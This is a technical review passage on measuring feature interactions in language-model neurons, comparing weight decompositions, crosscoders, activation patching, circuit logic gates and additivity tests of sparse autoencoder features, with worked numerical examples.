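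The most serious problem for studying how features combine is that a list of top tokens includes only tokens that strongly activated the downstream neuron. To learn whether joint activity upstream leads to high activation downstream, a researcher also needs the tokens that activated the upstream neurons together but not the downstream one. If "cleaver" strongly activated both the weapons neuron and the kitchen neuron but hardly activated the downstream neuron, it would not be among the downstream neuron's core tokens, so it would never count as evidence against phasing.

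## Interaction measured inside MLP layers

Researchers can avoid the gaps in lists of top tokens by measuring joint effects at the activation function on every token, including those that leave a neuron inactive. Several recent studies split the input of an MLP layer into parts and examine how the parts affect one another at the activation function. Joint effects appear either as a small correction to the separate effects or as the larger share of what a neuron computes, largely because the studies define interaction differently.

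### Pairs of weight components in GPT-2 Small

Yan and colleagues made the most direct measurement by applying the interaction contrast to layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition, approximates a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. The layer's input weights connect the 768 dimensions of the residual stream to 3,072 neurons, and the decomposition puts 1,536 units in between. Each unit computes one number from a limited set of stream dimensions and adds multiples of it to the pre-activations of a limited set of neurons. A unit is therefore a fixed path through the weights and, unlike a feature, need not correspond to a property of the text. The interaction analysis identifies units only by number.

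The researchers subtracted one unit's contribution, the other's, or both from a real token's input to get a contrast for each neuron. They then multiplied these contrasts by the layer's output weights to get the vector that the interaction adds to the residual stream.

The separate effect of a unit is the change in the layer's output when only that unit's contribution disappears. Yan and colleagues calculated the typical size of each effect over 8,192 tokens (as a root mean square, which gives large values extra weight) and took the ratio

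R = joint effect / √(first separate effect × second separate effect)

For the most strongly interacting pair, the joint effect had a size of 2.096 and the separate effects had sizes of 11.127 and 8.089, so R was 0.221. Removing both units changes the output by the sum of the separate effects minus the joint effect. If the separate effects were perpendicular, their sum would have a size of about 13.8, and using it alone to predict the change would be off by about 15%.

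Most pairs interacted less. Yan and colleagues selected the 128 units with the largest estimated effect on the layer's output, which form 8,128 pairs. The mean R was 0.093, the median was 0.089 and the 99th percentile was 0.154. About a quarter of the pairs reached 0.10, but only four reached 0.20. Because the remaining units contribute less, they move neurons a shorter distance along GELU's curve, and their ratios are probably even lower.

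These numbers can be compared with R for the single neurons in the earlier arithmetic. A ReLU neuron that computes an exact AND has an R of 1, because removing either feature drops its output from 1 to 0, and the contrast is also 1. For a GELU neuron that receives 1 from each of two features, R is 0.81 if the input starts at −1, 0.24 if it starts at 0, and 0.07 if it starts at +1. The typical pair in GPT-2 Small therefore resembles a neuron whose input is already past the bend, where the effects nearly add.

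But R combines thousands of neurons and tokens, so it can be low even when the interaction is strong at a few of them. Suppose exact ANDs supplied 1% of two equally strong units' separate effects, measured by squared size, and the other 99% was perfectly additive. R would be 0.1, slightly above the measured average. The published ratios don't distinguish this case from a weak interaction at every neuron.

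The strongest pairs also tend to involve the same four units. Curvature predicts this, since a unit that pushes many neurons through the bend in their activation function changes the effect of every other unit that reaches those neurons. Some pairs interact more strongly than this predicts, so the strength of the individual units doesn't fully explain the interactions.

Yan and colleagues found a very different pattern in the layer's output weights, which they split into 768 units. Each unit computes one number from the neurons' activations and writes it to the stream in a fixed direction. Only addition happens after GELU, so the interaction contrast between these units is zero by construction, and they instead measured whether the contributions of two units vary together across tokens. The absolute correlation was below 0.005 in 95% of pairs, although one pair reached 0.345.

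These near-zero correlations are weak evidence that the units are independent. Because each unit writes in only one direction, the correlation between two contributions is the correlation between their strengths multiplied by the cosine similarity of their directions. The strengths often correlated noticeably, with a 95th percentile of 0.207, but the directions were nearly perpendicular, with a 95th percentile of 0.071, which is also what random directions in 768 dimensions would give. Correlation also differs from interaction, since two features can occur independently and still form an AND when they coincide.

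### What many small effects add up to

Even with an average R of only 0.093, pair effects can add up to a large total, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of units. Suppose that all units have separate effects of the same size and that every pair has an R of 0.093. If all the effects pointed in the same direction, the total pair effect of 23 units would match their total separate effect, and that of all 128 units would be almost six times as large. If the directions were unrelated, partial cancellation would reduce these ratios to about 31% and 74%. These estimates leave out joint effects of three or more units. The pairwise ratios alone therefore don't show whether the layer as a whole is close to additive.

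Replacing a whole MLP layer with a linear map gives some indication of how much features interact inside it, because a linear map is additive for any choice of features and so removes every joint effect within the layer. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) used the linear map that best reproduced the layer's outputs on 10,000 tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing a single layer raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by between 1.6% (layer 8) and 12.3% (the last layer), except in the first layer, where Balogh describes the damage as catastrophic. In GPT-2 Large, no single replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7%.

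Other models depended on the nonlinearity much more. Replacing layer 2 of Pythia-160M more than doubled perplexity. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer raised perplexity by 513%, while replacing the middle layers raised it by less than 4%. The results for GPT-2's middle layers therefore may not apply to early layers or to other model families.

Even if replacing a layer with a linear map barely hurts the model's performance, features may still have joint effects in that layer. The rest of the model may depend little on the layer for most text, or may compensate for the replacement's errors. The linear map can also imitate some interactions. For example, if two features nearly always occur together, their separate weights can include their joint effect. Balogh replaced one layer at a time in these tests, so the results don't show what would happen if every layer became linear.

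Most of the damage also came from a small minority of tokens. On most tokens, the linear map did about as well as the original layer. Context almost entirely determined which tokens were damaged most. In GPT-2 Medium, properties such as a token's frequency and part of speech explained at most 1.3% of the variation in damage. Balogh also listed tokens that seemed to need the nonlinearity in one set of Wikipedia articles, but the damage on those tokens barely correlated with the damage on them in other articles (0.04). Pichat and colleagues' token lists average over contexts, so they would not show joint effects of this kind even if those effects were large.

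Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, also report that MLP layers are approximately linear, here as functions from learned input features to learned output features. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the input of an MLP layer in Pythia models and another on its output, with a penalty that makes each output feature depend on only a few input features.

This fits the additive account, but a response can be linear in each feature separately without being additive. The product x_A·x_B, for example, is linear in either feature when the other is fixed, yet it is a pure interaction. To show that two features add, a researcher has to vary both and check that the slope for one stays the same when the other changes.

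### How far one feature dominates a neuron

A layer's output combines the effects of thousands of neurons, some of which may cancel out. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead examines individual neurons in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes simple stories from instructions. Its features come from a crosscoder, which Anthropic (2024) introduced as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder uses a single set of features to approximate the activations of several layers. This one has 1,536 features, with about 20 active on a typical token, and covers 17 places in the model.

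A feature's contribution to a neuron is the feature's strength multiplied by the fit between its direction and the neuron's input weights. This fit is much like the connection weight between two neurons. The dominant feature is the one with the largest absolute contribution to a given neuron on a given token, so it can change from token to token. On average, it accounted for 30% of the sum of all absolute contributions, whereas each feature would account for 5% if 20 features contributed equally. The typical neuron therefore has a clear leading feature, but most of its input comes from the others.

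To test how much the other features matter, the researchers kept only the dominant feature's contribution at each neuron in the model's second layer. They scored the result on a scale where 1 means the model predicts as well as the original and 0 means it predicts no better than with the layer's output set to zero. Keeping only the dominant feature retained 10% of the score that the crosscoder reached with all its features.

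This is strong evidence that neurons use many features at once, but not that the features interact. Suppose a neuron adds its inputs and receives 3 from its dominant feature and 1 from each of seven others. Its output falls from 10 to 3 when only the dominant feature remains, even though the features don't interact.

The study's interaction metric has the same ambiguity. It comes from an attempt to prove limits on a model's error by treating each neuron as if it depended only on its dominant feature. Every other feature then creates an error, and the metric is the largest error it could cause. For dominant feature i and another feature j at neuron k, it is

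I(i, j) = (length of k's output weights) × |contribution of j to k| / N

where N adjusts for the size of the residual stream in that layer. The activation function doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the strength of the dominant feature. The table compares the metric with the interaction contrast for a ReLU neuron that receives 2 from one feature and 1 from another. To keep it simple, the output weights have length 1 and N is 1.

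| Starting input | Neither | Larger alone | Smaller alone | Both | Contrast | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The metric is 1 whether the neuron adds the features, computes their AND, or is inactive. It measures whether a second feature contributes to the neuron's input, which is necessary for interaction but doesn't prove it.

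The metric is still useful as an upper limit on interaction. The slope of ReLU is between 0 and 1, so the contrast between two features can't exceed the smaller of their contributions. A pair with a low value at a neuron therefore can't interact much there, but a pair with a high value might not either.

High values also seem to identify features with related meanings. The researchers used the metric to sort the crosscoder's features into 73 clusters, then gave GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from a cluster and asked it to pick another member from five candidates. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. As with Pichat and colleagues' token groups, the similarity between features that contribute to the same neurons doesn't show how those features combine.

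### Training a crosscoder to separate the features

In a further experiment, the researchers trained new crosscoders with a penalty on every contribution to a neuron except the dominant one. This changed the features that describe the model, but not the model itself. The dominant feature's share rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in the error of reconstructing the activations. Raising the share to 80% increased that error by about 20%. The features remained about as easy to interpret, and the trade-off was similar in Pythia models of very different sizes.

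Under a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron retained 63% of the score with all features, up from 10%. When the penalty was five times as strong, the crosscoder scored only half as high as the standard crosscoder in the same layer, even with all its features. The method also works less well deeper in the model, where even a complete set of features recovers little of what the MLP layer does. The average score was above 0.9 in the first layer but only 0.13 in the last.

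The jump from 10% to 63% shows that the number of features a neuron appears to combine depends heavily on how researchers define the features. The penalized crosscoder may have found properties that are closer to what the model represents. It may also have moved some combinations into the features themselves. In the "knife" example, a standard crosscoder might describe the token with separate features for weapons and kitchen tools, while a penalized one might use a single feature for household blades. The downstream neuron would then have one dominant input, but the model would still have to combine the two properties somewhere. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

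### The Shapley–Taylor index

The researchers measured departures from additivity with an index that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) developed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* to explain a model's predictions. The index divides the output among individual features and pairs of features. The term for an individual feature is the change in output when that feature is added to an empty input. The term for a pair is its interaction contrast, averaged over all possible orders of the features. For each order, the contrast is computed with only those other features present that come before both members of the pair.

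The averaging matters because the contrast depends on what else is active. For example, a ReLU neuron with a starting input of −2 and three features, A, B and C, that each add 1 outputs 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. The contrast for A and B is 0 without C and 1 with C. C comes before both A and B in a third of all orders, so their pair term is 1/3. The other two pairs also have terms of 1/3 and the individual terms are all zero, so the terms add up to the full output of 1.

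The terms always add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that their index is the only one with this property and four other natural ones, such as treating interchangeable features equally. But as the example shows, the pair terms also contain joint effects of three or more features, so a large pair term doesn't prove that two features have a special relationship.

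When *Interactions between crosscoder features* applied the index to each neuron's activation, the pair terms outweighed the individual terms in the standard crosscoder. With the penalty, the individual terms were larger. The pair terms are much better evidence of interaction than the study's own metric, because they would be zero if the neurons only added their inputs.

Many weak interactions could produce this result without any strong one, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the small ratios in GPT-2 Small. Twenty active features have 20 individual terms and 190 pair terms. If every individual term had a size of 1, pair terms of only about 0.11 each would give the same total. This is close to the average R of 0.093, although the two measures are defined differently and come from different models. The study also summed the terms' absolute values, so pair terms that cancel in the neuron's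 output still increase the total.

Some pair terms may also have little to do with combining properties of the text. The index starts from a neuron that receives only its bias, and the crosscoder has no constant term. If the model's residual stream contains a large constant component, as Tuomi found in other models, the crosscoder has to represent it with features that are nearly always active. Suppose this component adds −1 to a GELU neuron with no bias, and one real feature adds 1. Their individual terms are about −0.16 and 0.84, but together they produce an output of 0, so the pair term is about −0.68. This is a large interaction, even though the input contains only one informative feature. Leaving constant components in place when calculating the contrast, as Yan and colleagues do for everything outside the pair, avoids this problem.

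### Where weight components meet

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, measured interaction more loosely, as how much pairs of weight subcomponents contribute to the same neurons on the same tokens. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and GELU neurons, and split each of its weight matrices into subcomponents. Like Yan and colleagues' units, each subcomponent computes one number from its input and writes it in one direction. The researchers found them differently, by training them so that the model needs as few as possible on any token, and so that removing the others, in any combination, changes its predictions as little as possible. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use across the model, but only about 205 mattered at a typical token position.

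Bushnaq and colleagues measured the interaction between two subcomponents of the weights that feed the neurons by multiplying two overlaps. The weight overlap is high when both subcomponents have large weights to the same neurons. The activation overlap is high when both are strongly active and matter to the model's output on the same tokens. They divided each overlap by its value for the first subcomponent paired with itself, so a result of 1 means the second subcomponent matters about as much at those neurons as the first.

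The result depends on which subcomponent comes first. Suppose subcomponent A has weights of 2, 1 and 0 to three neurons and activations of 3 and 1 on two tokens, while B has weights of 1, 0 and 1 and activations of 1 and 0. Multiplying their weights neuron by neuron and adding the products gives 2, and multiplying their activations token by token and adding the products gives 3. For A paired with itself, the two values are 5 and 10, so B's importance to A is 2/5 × 3/10 = 0.12. For B paired with itself, they are 2 and 1, so A's importance to B is 2/2 × 3/1 = 3. The asymmetry is deliberate, because when A supplies most of the input to the neurons they share, A largely determines where B's contribution falls on GELU's curve, while B has little effect on where A's falls.

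In the model's first layer, most pairs had values far below 1. Many of the high values were between subcomponents that a separate clustering method had grouped together because they tend to be needed on the same tokens. Others came from a few subcomponents that overlap with nearly all the rest. The second layer had many more high values. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect this is partly because their decomposition worked poorly there.

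They also give a reason to expect little interaction between unrelated computations. If one part of a layer recalls which city the Eiffel Tower is in and another does arithmetic with months, any interaction between them would only cause errors, so training should discourage it. This is plausible, but the constructions for computing many ANDs with shared neurons show that a network can tolerate some interference if it averages over enough neurons. Training the subcomponents to be removable in any combination may also favour decompositions with less overlap between them.

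Bushnaq and colleagues call their measure crude and note that it doesn't show how much these interactions affect the model's output. Like the crosscoder metric, it leaves out the activation function. Two subcomponents whose shared neurons all operate in the straight part of GELU would have a high value even though their effects simply add.

### Different measures and different units

The table shows why the results can't be compared directly. A measure that would give the same value even if the neurons were purely additive can identify pairs that might interact but can't show that they do.

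| Study and measure | Units | Where it measures | Value if the neurons only added their inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, ratio R | Paths through factored weights | Output of one layer in GPT-2 Small | Zero |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features*, interaction metric | Learned features | Input of single neurons in a story-writing model | Unchanged |
| *Interactions between crosscoder features*, Shapley–Taylor pair terms | Learned features | Activation of single neurons in the same model | Zero |
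| Bushnaq and colleagues, overlap | Subcomponents of the weights | Input of a layer's neurons in a four-layer model | Unchanged |

Even the two measures that detect departures from additivity depend on the choice of units. For example, a ReLU neuron might have a starting input of −1 and receive a total of 2 from the current token. If two units supply 1 each, the contrast is 1. If a different decomposition assigns the whole 2 to one unit, there is no pair and so no interaction, although the neuron's output is the same. If 20 units contribute equally, each pair has a contrast of zero, because removing any two units still leaves the neuron above its threshold. The average interaction between pairs can therefore be small even when the interaction between groups of the same units is large.

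This makes it important to choose units for reasons other than how little they interact. The units in GPT-2 Small come from a compact approximation of the weights, and the standard crosscoder features come from reconstructing activations, so neither method explicitly rewards additivity. The penalized crosscoder discourages shared input to neurons, so its low interaction is partly a result of the penalty.

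None of the three models has gated neurons, so the joint effects at their activation functions don't require a separate sensitivity to how many features are active.

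## Predicting the effect of a combination from its parts

A strong joint effect at an activation function may not affect the model's output, because later layers can cancel it or leave it unused. They can also amplify it or create new joint effects. Some researchers therefore remove, restore or add several components at once and check whether the change in output matches the sum of the components' separate effects.

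### Corrupting and restoring components

Much of this work comes from the search for circuits, the small parts of a model that produce a particular behavior. A common test case is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A corrupted version of the prompt replaces the second "John" with "Alice", so nothing in the text favors Mary over John.

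*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways to test any component using the two prompts, called noising and denoising. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the component's activation with the one from the corrupted run. If the answer gets worse, the component was necessary. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but restores the component's clean activation. If the right answer returns, the component was sufficient.

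Noising and denoising measure the two halves of the interaction contrast. Suppose components A and B feed a third component, and let f(A, B) be the result, with 1 for a clean activation and 0 for a corrupted one. Noising A measures f(1,1) − f(0,1), the effect of A when B is intact. Denoising A measures f(1,0) − f(0,0), the effect of A when B is corrupted. The contrast is the first difference minus the second, so the two tests agree only if the effects of A and B add.

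Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this to sort connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates. They illustrate the gates with a tiny transformer in which two attention heads, A and B, feed one activation function. Each head writes 1, except in the ADDER gate, where B writes 1.5.

| Gate | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Noising A | Denoising A | Contrast |
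|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR gate, noising either input alone changes nothing because the other still holds the output at 1, so testing one input at a time in the clean run misses the gate. In the AND gate, denoising either input alone changes nothing because the other is still corrupted, so testing one input at a time in the corrupted run misses that gate. Both tests find both inputs of the ADDER gate.

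Most circuit searches use only noising. If such a search deletes each connection that seems unimportant before testing the next, it keeps only one of the two inputs to an OR gate. It keeps whichever input it tests last, because the output depends on that input once the other is gone. Two runs of the same method can therefore produce different circuits for the same behavior if they test the connections in different orders.

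### Logic gates in GPT-2 Small

Chen and colleagues ran both noising and denoising searches on GPT-2 Small. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same receiving component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, repeating this 30 times for each receiving component.

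For AND gates, removing two connections had about the same effect as removing one, because losing either input disables the gate. For OR gates, removing one connection had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two connections had a much larger effect than removing one.

These results support the AND and OR labels better than the ADDER label. Addition requires the second removal to have as large an effect as the first, but the experiment shows only that it has some effect. The change is also measured by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. Two equal logit changes that add would therefore produce about four times the divergence of one, so doubling is the wrong benchmark for additivity.

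The ADDER label is also loose, because it requires only that a connection matter in both tests. Suppose the output is 0 with neither input, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. Noising A lowers the output by 2, and denoising A raises it by 1. With a cutoff of 0.5, the connection counts as ADDER, although the contrast is 1 and exact addition would give 0.

Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates contribute considerably more to the output than AND or OR gates, which contribute about equally. This fits the additive account, but the labelling may explain part of the difference. A connection with a large effect is more likely to pass the cutoff in both tests, even if it also interacts with others.

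The proportions of the gates depended on the search method. One method, ACDC, keeps every connection whose effect exceeds a cutoff and found nearly equal numbers of all three types. Another, EdgePruning, learns which connections to keep and found far more ADDER connections than AND or OR. Chen and colleagues explain that EdgePruning scores connections individually, so the inputs of an AND gate share the gate's effect and each looks less important.

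They also matched the sizes of the noising and denoising circuits. If the sizes are exactly equal, there must be as many AND connections as OR connections, because each group is one circuit minus the connections that both share. The proportions are therefore weak evidence of how often the model performs each operation.

The functions of the connected heads are more informative, because the labelling didn't use them. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues repeated patterns, needed input from both a head that detects repeated tokens and one that carries information about the previous token. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, which can replace one another. One would expect this if the labels reflect real differences.

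None of this transfers directly to single neurons, because the senders and receivers are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. An MLP block could behave as an AND gate because a few of its neurons compute exact ANDs, or because many have small positive contrasts. An attention head can combine two inputs without using any neurons, since it multiplies a vector from one position by a vector from another, and the product determines how much information it moves between them.

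The gates are also specific to one set of weights. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, applied the framework to Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning and found that circuits moved to other components, even for a task the model had already largely mastered.

### Why an output effect has no single location

In a simple enough circuit, one neuron produces the interaction seen at the output. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a prediction of "Prize". Denoising either input alone does nothing, but denoising the neuron restores the answer because its clean activation contains the result of combining the two inputs with AND. Real models have many more routes from a component to the output.

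In GPT-2 Small, three name-moving heads help write "Mary" in the example about the store. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit difference, by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads that matter little in the intact model make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups together with the three main heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

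The model can behave like an OR gate here without any component that receives both inputs and computes OR. When the main heads are removed, their output is missing from the residual stream that the backup heads read, so the backup heads write something different. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but kept the backup heads' outputs at their original values, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. The joint effect therefore comes from a change in how other parts of the model respond.

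In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a general version. They treat one component as the first input and everything that bypasses it as the second. A bypass always exists because the residual stream carries earlier results past every component. The noising effect then equals the denoising effect plus an interaction term, which is the same four-part contrast measured at the output.

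The size of this term depends on how much the component changes between the two prompts, how much the bypass changes, and the average curvature of everything downstream. That curvature came from one activation function in the case of two features at a single neuron, but here it comes from every later activation function, attention head and layer normalization, so the interaction can't be attributed to the component, its bypass or any one later neuron. The interaction is zero if the rest of the model is affine (linear apart from a constant) over the relevant range, or if the effects of the component and its bypass add for some other reason.

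The choice of corrupted prompt might also change whether a connection is classified as ADDER or AND. For subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in one word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically (rank correlation .996). For indirect objects, where the prompts were more heavily altered, the correlation was .509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was .15.

Because of interactions between components, corrupting more of a model can have a smaller effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small with corrupted ones, which lowered the preference for the correct name by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7.

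The output measure can itself create an interaction. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and each of two features adds 2 to the logit difference in favor of the right one. If the difference starts at −4, the probability of the right answer is 2% with neither feature, 12% with one and 50% with both. The contrast is 0.28, which looks like a partial AND. If the difference starts at 0, the probabilities are 50%, 88% and 98%, and the contrast is −0.28, which looks like a partial OR. In both cases, the features are exactly additive in logits. Accuracy is even worse than probability, because it changes only when a feature pushes the right answer into first place. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most for this reason, although the final layer normalization makes even that measure not perfectly linear.

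The reverse inference fails as well, because strong interactions inside a model can leave an additive output. Take two features that each contribute 1, and let z = x_A + x_B − 1. One neuron computes ReLU(z) and has an output weight of 1. Another computes ReLU(−z) and has an output weight of −1. The first neuron produces 0, 0, 0, 1 and the second 1, 0, 0, 0, so each has a contrast of 1. Together they write

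ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z

which is purely additive. An experiment at the output would find no interaction, although one neuron responds only when both features are present and the other only when both are absent. Interactions can also disappear because later layers don't use them, or because they affect tokens that the researcher isn't measuring.

### How far separate feature effects go

Output experiments can measure how accurately a combination's effect can be predicted when interactions are ignored, although they can't locate those interactions. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They removed the contributions of a random subset of these features from the residual stream, left everything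 else in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error, and ran the remaining layers. They recorded a single number for the output, usually a logit difference.

Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, of which Ma and colleagues sampled 384 per prompt. They fitted prediction models to 256 of these and tested them on the other 128. The first-order model has a constant and one coefficient for each feature, so it can only add up the features' separate effects. The pairwise model also has a coefficient for each of the 120 pairs.

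Their SAE additivity residual, SAR, is the share of the output's variance that a model of a given order leaves unexplained. With g for the output and ĝ₁ for the best first-order prediction,

SAR₁ = average of (g − ĝ₁)² / variance of g

where both the average and the variance run over the subsets. SAR₂ is the same quantity for the best pairwise model. If each feature has an even chance of staying, the difference has a simple form:

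SAR₁ − SAR₂ = Σ (average contrast of the pair)² / (16 × variance of g)

The sum runs over all pairs. Each pair's contrast is averaged over the possible selections of the other features, so positive and negative contrasts can cancel within a pair.

A small residual is easy to mistake for a weak interaction. For an exact AND of two features, the four outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 have a variance of 3/16 and a contrast of 1, so SAR₁ is 1/16 divided by 3/16, or one third. An additive model therefore explains two thirds of the variance. The residual reaches 1 for an exclusive or, where neither feature has any effect on average.

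Other features make the residual a smaller fraction of the variance. If 14 more features each independently add 1 to the output, the variance rises to about 3.69 and the residual fraction falls to 0.017, although the AND is still exact.

The main experiments covered 18 settings, combining three models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B) with six behaviors. The behaviors were copying a name, subject–verb agreement, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object and comparing numbers. The median first-order residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so adding up separate effects typically explained 92% to 98% of the variance. That is accurate enough for a rough prediction, but the diluted AND shows that a few strong interactions can exist even when the residual is small.

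### Learned features against rotated ones

Ma and colleagues also tested whether this near-additivity is due to the features themselves. They replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures of them, which came from the same subspace and added up to the same total. Keeping all the mixtures therefore gave the original activation, and the rest of the model was unchanged, so the only difference was how the activation was divided into parts.

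The learned features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 settings. In Mistral, the gap was large for subject–verb agreement (0.022 versus 0.120) but very small for number comparison (0.065 versus 0.066).

Learned features are better units for additive predictions than arbitrary directions, but some of this advantage may come from concentrating an effect in a few features rather than from weaker interactions between features. Suppose a single learned feature causes the whole effect. The output then takes only two values, depending on whether that feature is present, and a first-order model fits it perfectly however nonlinear the later layers are. Random mixing spreads the feature over many parts, which then have to combine to produce the effect.

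The residual also tended to be smaller when less computation remained after the intervention. It fell between the earliest and latest layers tested in eight of nine comparisons. In GPT-2 Small, which the researchers tested only on copying names, it fell from 0.298 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. The random mixtures showed the same pattern, so the trend doesn't come only from better features in late layers. Removing half of each contribution instead of all of it lowered the residual in eight of nine settings, as one would expect if smaller changes pass through less curvature.

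### What pairs add

Ma and colleagues found that pairwise terms improved the predictions in all 18 settings. The average rank fidelity, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs on the test subsets, rose from .9782 to .9959. The extra coefficients alone don't explain the gain, because replacing the 120 pairs with 120 randomly chosen groups of three features gave worse predictions than the pairwise model in all 18 settings.

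The first-order model's ranking was already close to perfect, which left little room for improvement. A model can also rank outputs correctly while getting their values wrong. For example, an additive model of a single AND correctly gives its highest output when both inputs are on, even though it gets all four values wrong.

Addition did much worse in an experiment on steering, which means adding feature directions to a model's activations to change its behavior. The researchers took 16 published features for Llama 3.1 8B whose activity correlated with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions with each of 1,024 combinations, using half of the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

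| Model | Unexplained variance | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | .6424 | .5874 |
| Pairwise | .3891 | .7790 |

In this experiment, a researcher who knew only the separate effects would often choose the wrong combination. But unlike the other experiments, this one measures accuracy, which can show interactions even when the effects on the logits are additive. It also adds 16 features in 16 different layers, so early additions change the activations that later features are added to. The large residual therefore can't be attributed to either cause alone, let alone to particular neurons.

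Pairwise terms raised rank fidelity in ten of the exam's 14 subjects, most of all in chemistry (from .317 to .713), and lowered it in the other four, most of all in law (from .506 to .416). Overfitting is a likely reason for the four declines, because a pairwise model has 137 coefficients to fit and accuracy on a subject's 100 questions can only change in steps of one percentage point. The residual is also uncertain, because the first-order estimate was .777 instead of .642 in a smaller version of the experiment with the same 16 features.

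### A dictionary with products of features

The SAEs in these experiments are additive by design, since they rebuild an activation as a sum of feature directions. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, changed this by letting the dictionary use products of features. The encoder, which works out how active each feature is, stays as it was. It applies a linear map and keeps the 64 strongest of 16,384 features. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

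x̂ = b + Σ zᵢaᵢ + λ₂ Σ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. The vector bᵢⱼ is for the pair of features i and j, and cᵢⱼₖ is for the group of features i, j and k. λ₂ and λ₃ set the overall weight of the products. When both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

The paper's main example is the word "Starbucks" in a text about espresso. Two PolySAE features are active on it, one for "star" and one for "coffee" and "tea". Suppose that, in three dimensions, "star" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "coffee" has (0, 1, 0), and their product contributes (0, 0, 1), a direction for brands. With both features at strength 1, an ordinary SAE with only these two features produces (1, 1, 0), which could equally describe a text that mentions coffee and stars separately. PolySAE produces (1, 1, 1). Neither feature alone contributes to the third dimension,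 so the interaction contrast is (0, 0, 1).

An ordinary SAE can produce the same vector if it has an additional feature for "Starbucks". PolySAE instead describes the vector in terms of its parts. As with the crosscoder that researchers penalized for sharing neurons, the choice of dictionary determines whether "Starbucks" appears as one feature or as a combination of two.

A separate vector for every pair would be impractical. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, and in GPT-2 Small each vector would need 768 numbers. PolySAE instead compresses the feature strengths into 64 weighted sums, squares each sum, and maps the squares back to the activation. Squaring creates the products, because (u₁z₁ + u₂z₂)² contains the term 2u₁u₂z₁z₂. All pairs share the same 64 sums, so the added parameters make the SAE only about 3% larger. Squaring also creates terms in z₁² and z₂², which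 let a single feature's contribution vary nonlinearly with its strength. Some of the product terms' effect may therefore come from single features rather than combinations.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs on four language models, using three ways of selecting the active features. They tested how clearly a single feature marks a property of a text, such as its language or topic, by giving a simple classifier one feature at a time. The average F1 score (out of 100) was about 8 points higher with PolySAE. In GPT-2 Small, it rose from 67.1 to 77.9 with the standard selection method.

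Much of this advantage comes from gathering information into one feature. When the classifier could use five features, the ordinary SAE for GPT-2 Small gained 15.2 points to reach 82.3, while PolySAE gained 6.8 to reach 84.7. For Gemma 2 2B with the same selection method, the ordinary SAE ends up ahead, at 84.6 against 77.6.

PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the 12 comparisons, equal in two and lower in three, though the differences were mostly small. If products of these features made up a large part of the activations, PolySAE should have had a clear advantage, because its decoder can represent them. Either the products make up only a small part, or the ordinary SAE already represents them with dedicated features.

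A product term might also just reflect how often features occur together. To check this, the researchers compared the strength of each pair's learned interaction with how often both features were active on the same token. The correlation was .06, compared with .82 between the same counts and the covariance of the two activations for ordinary SAE features.

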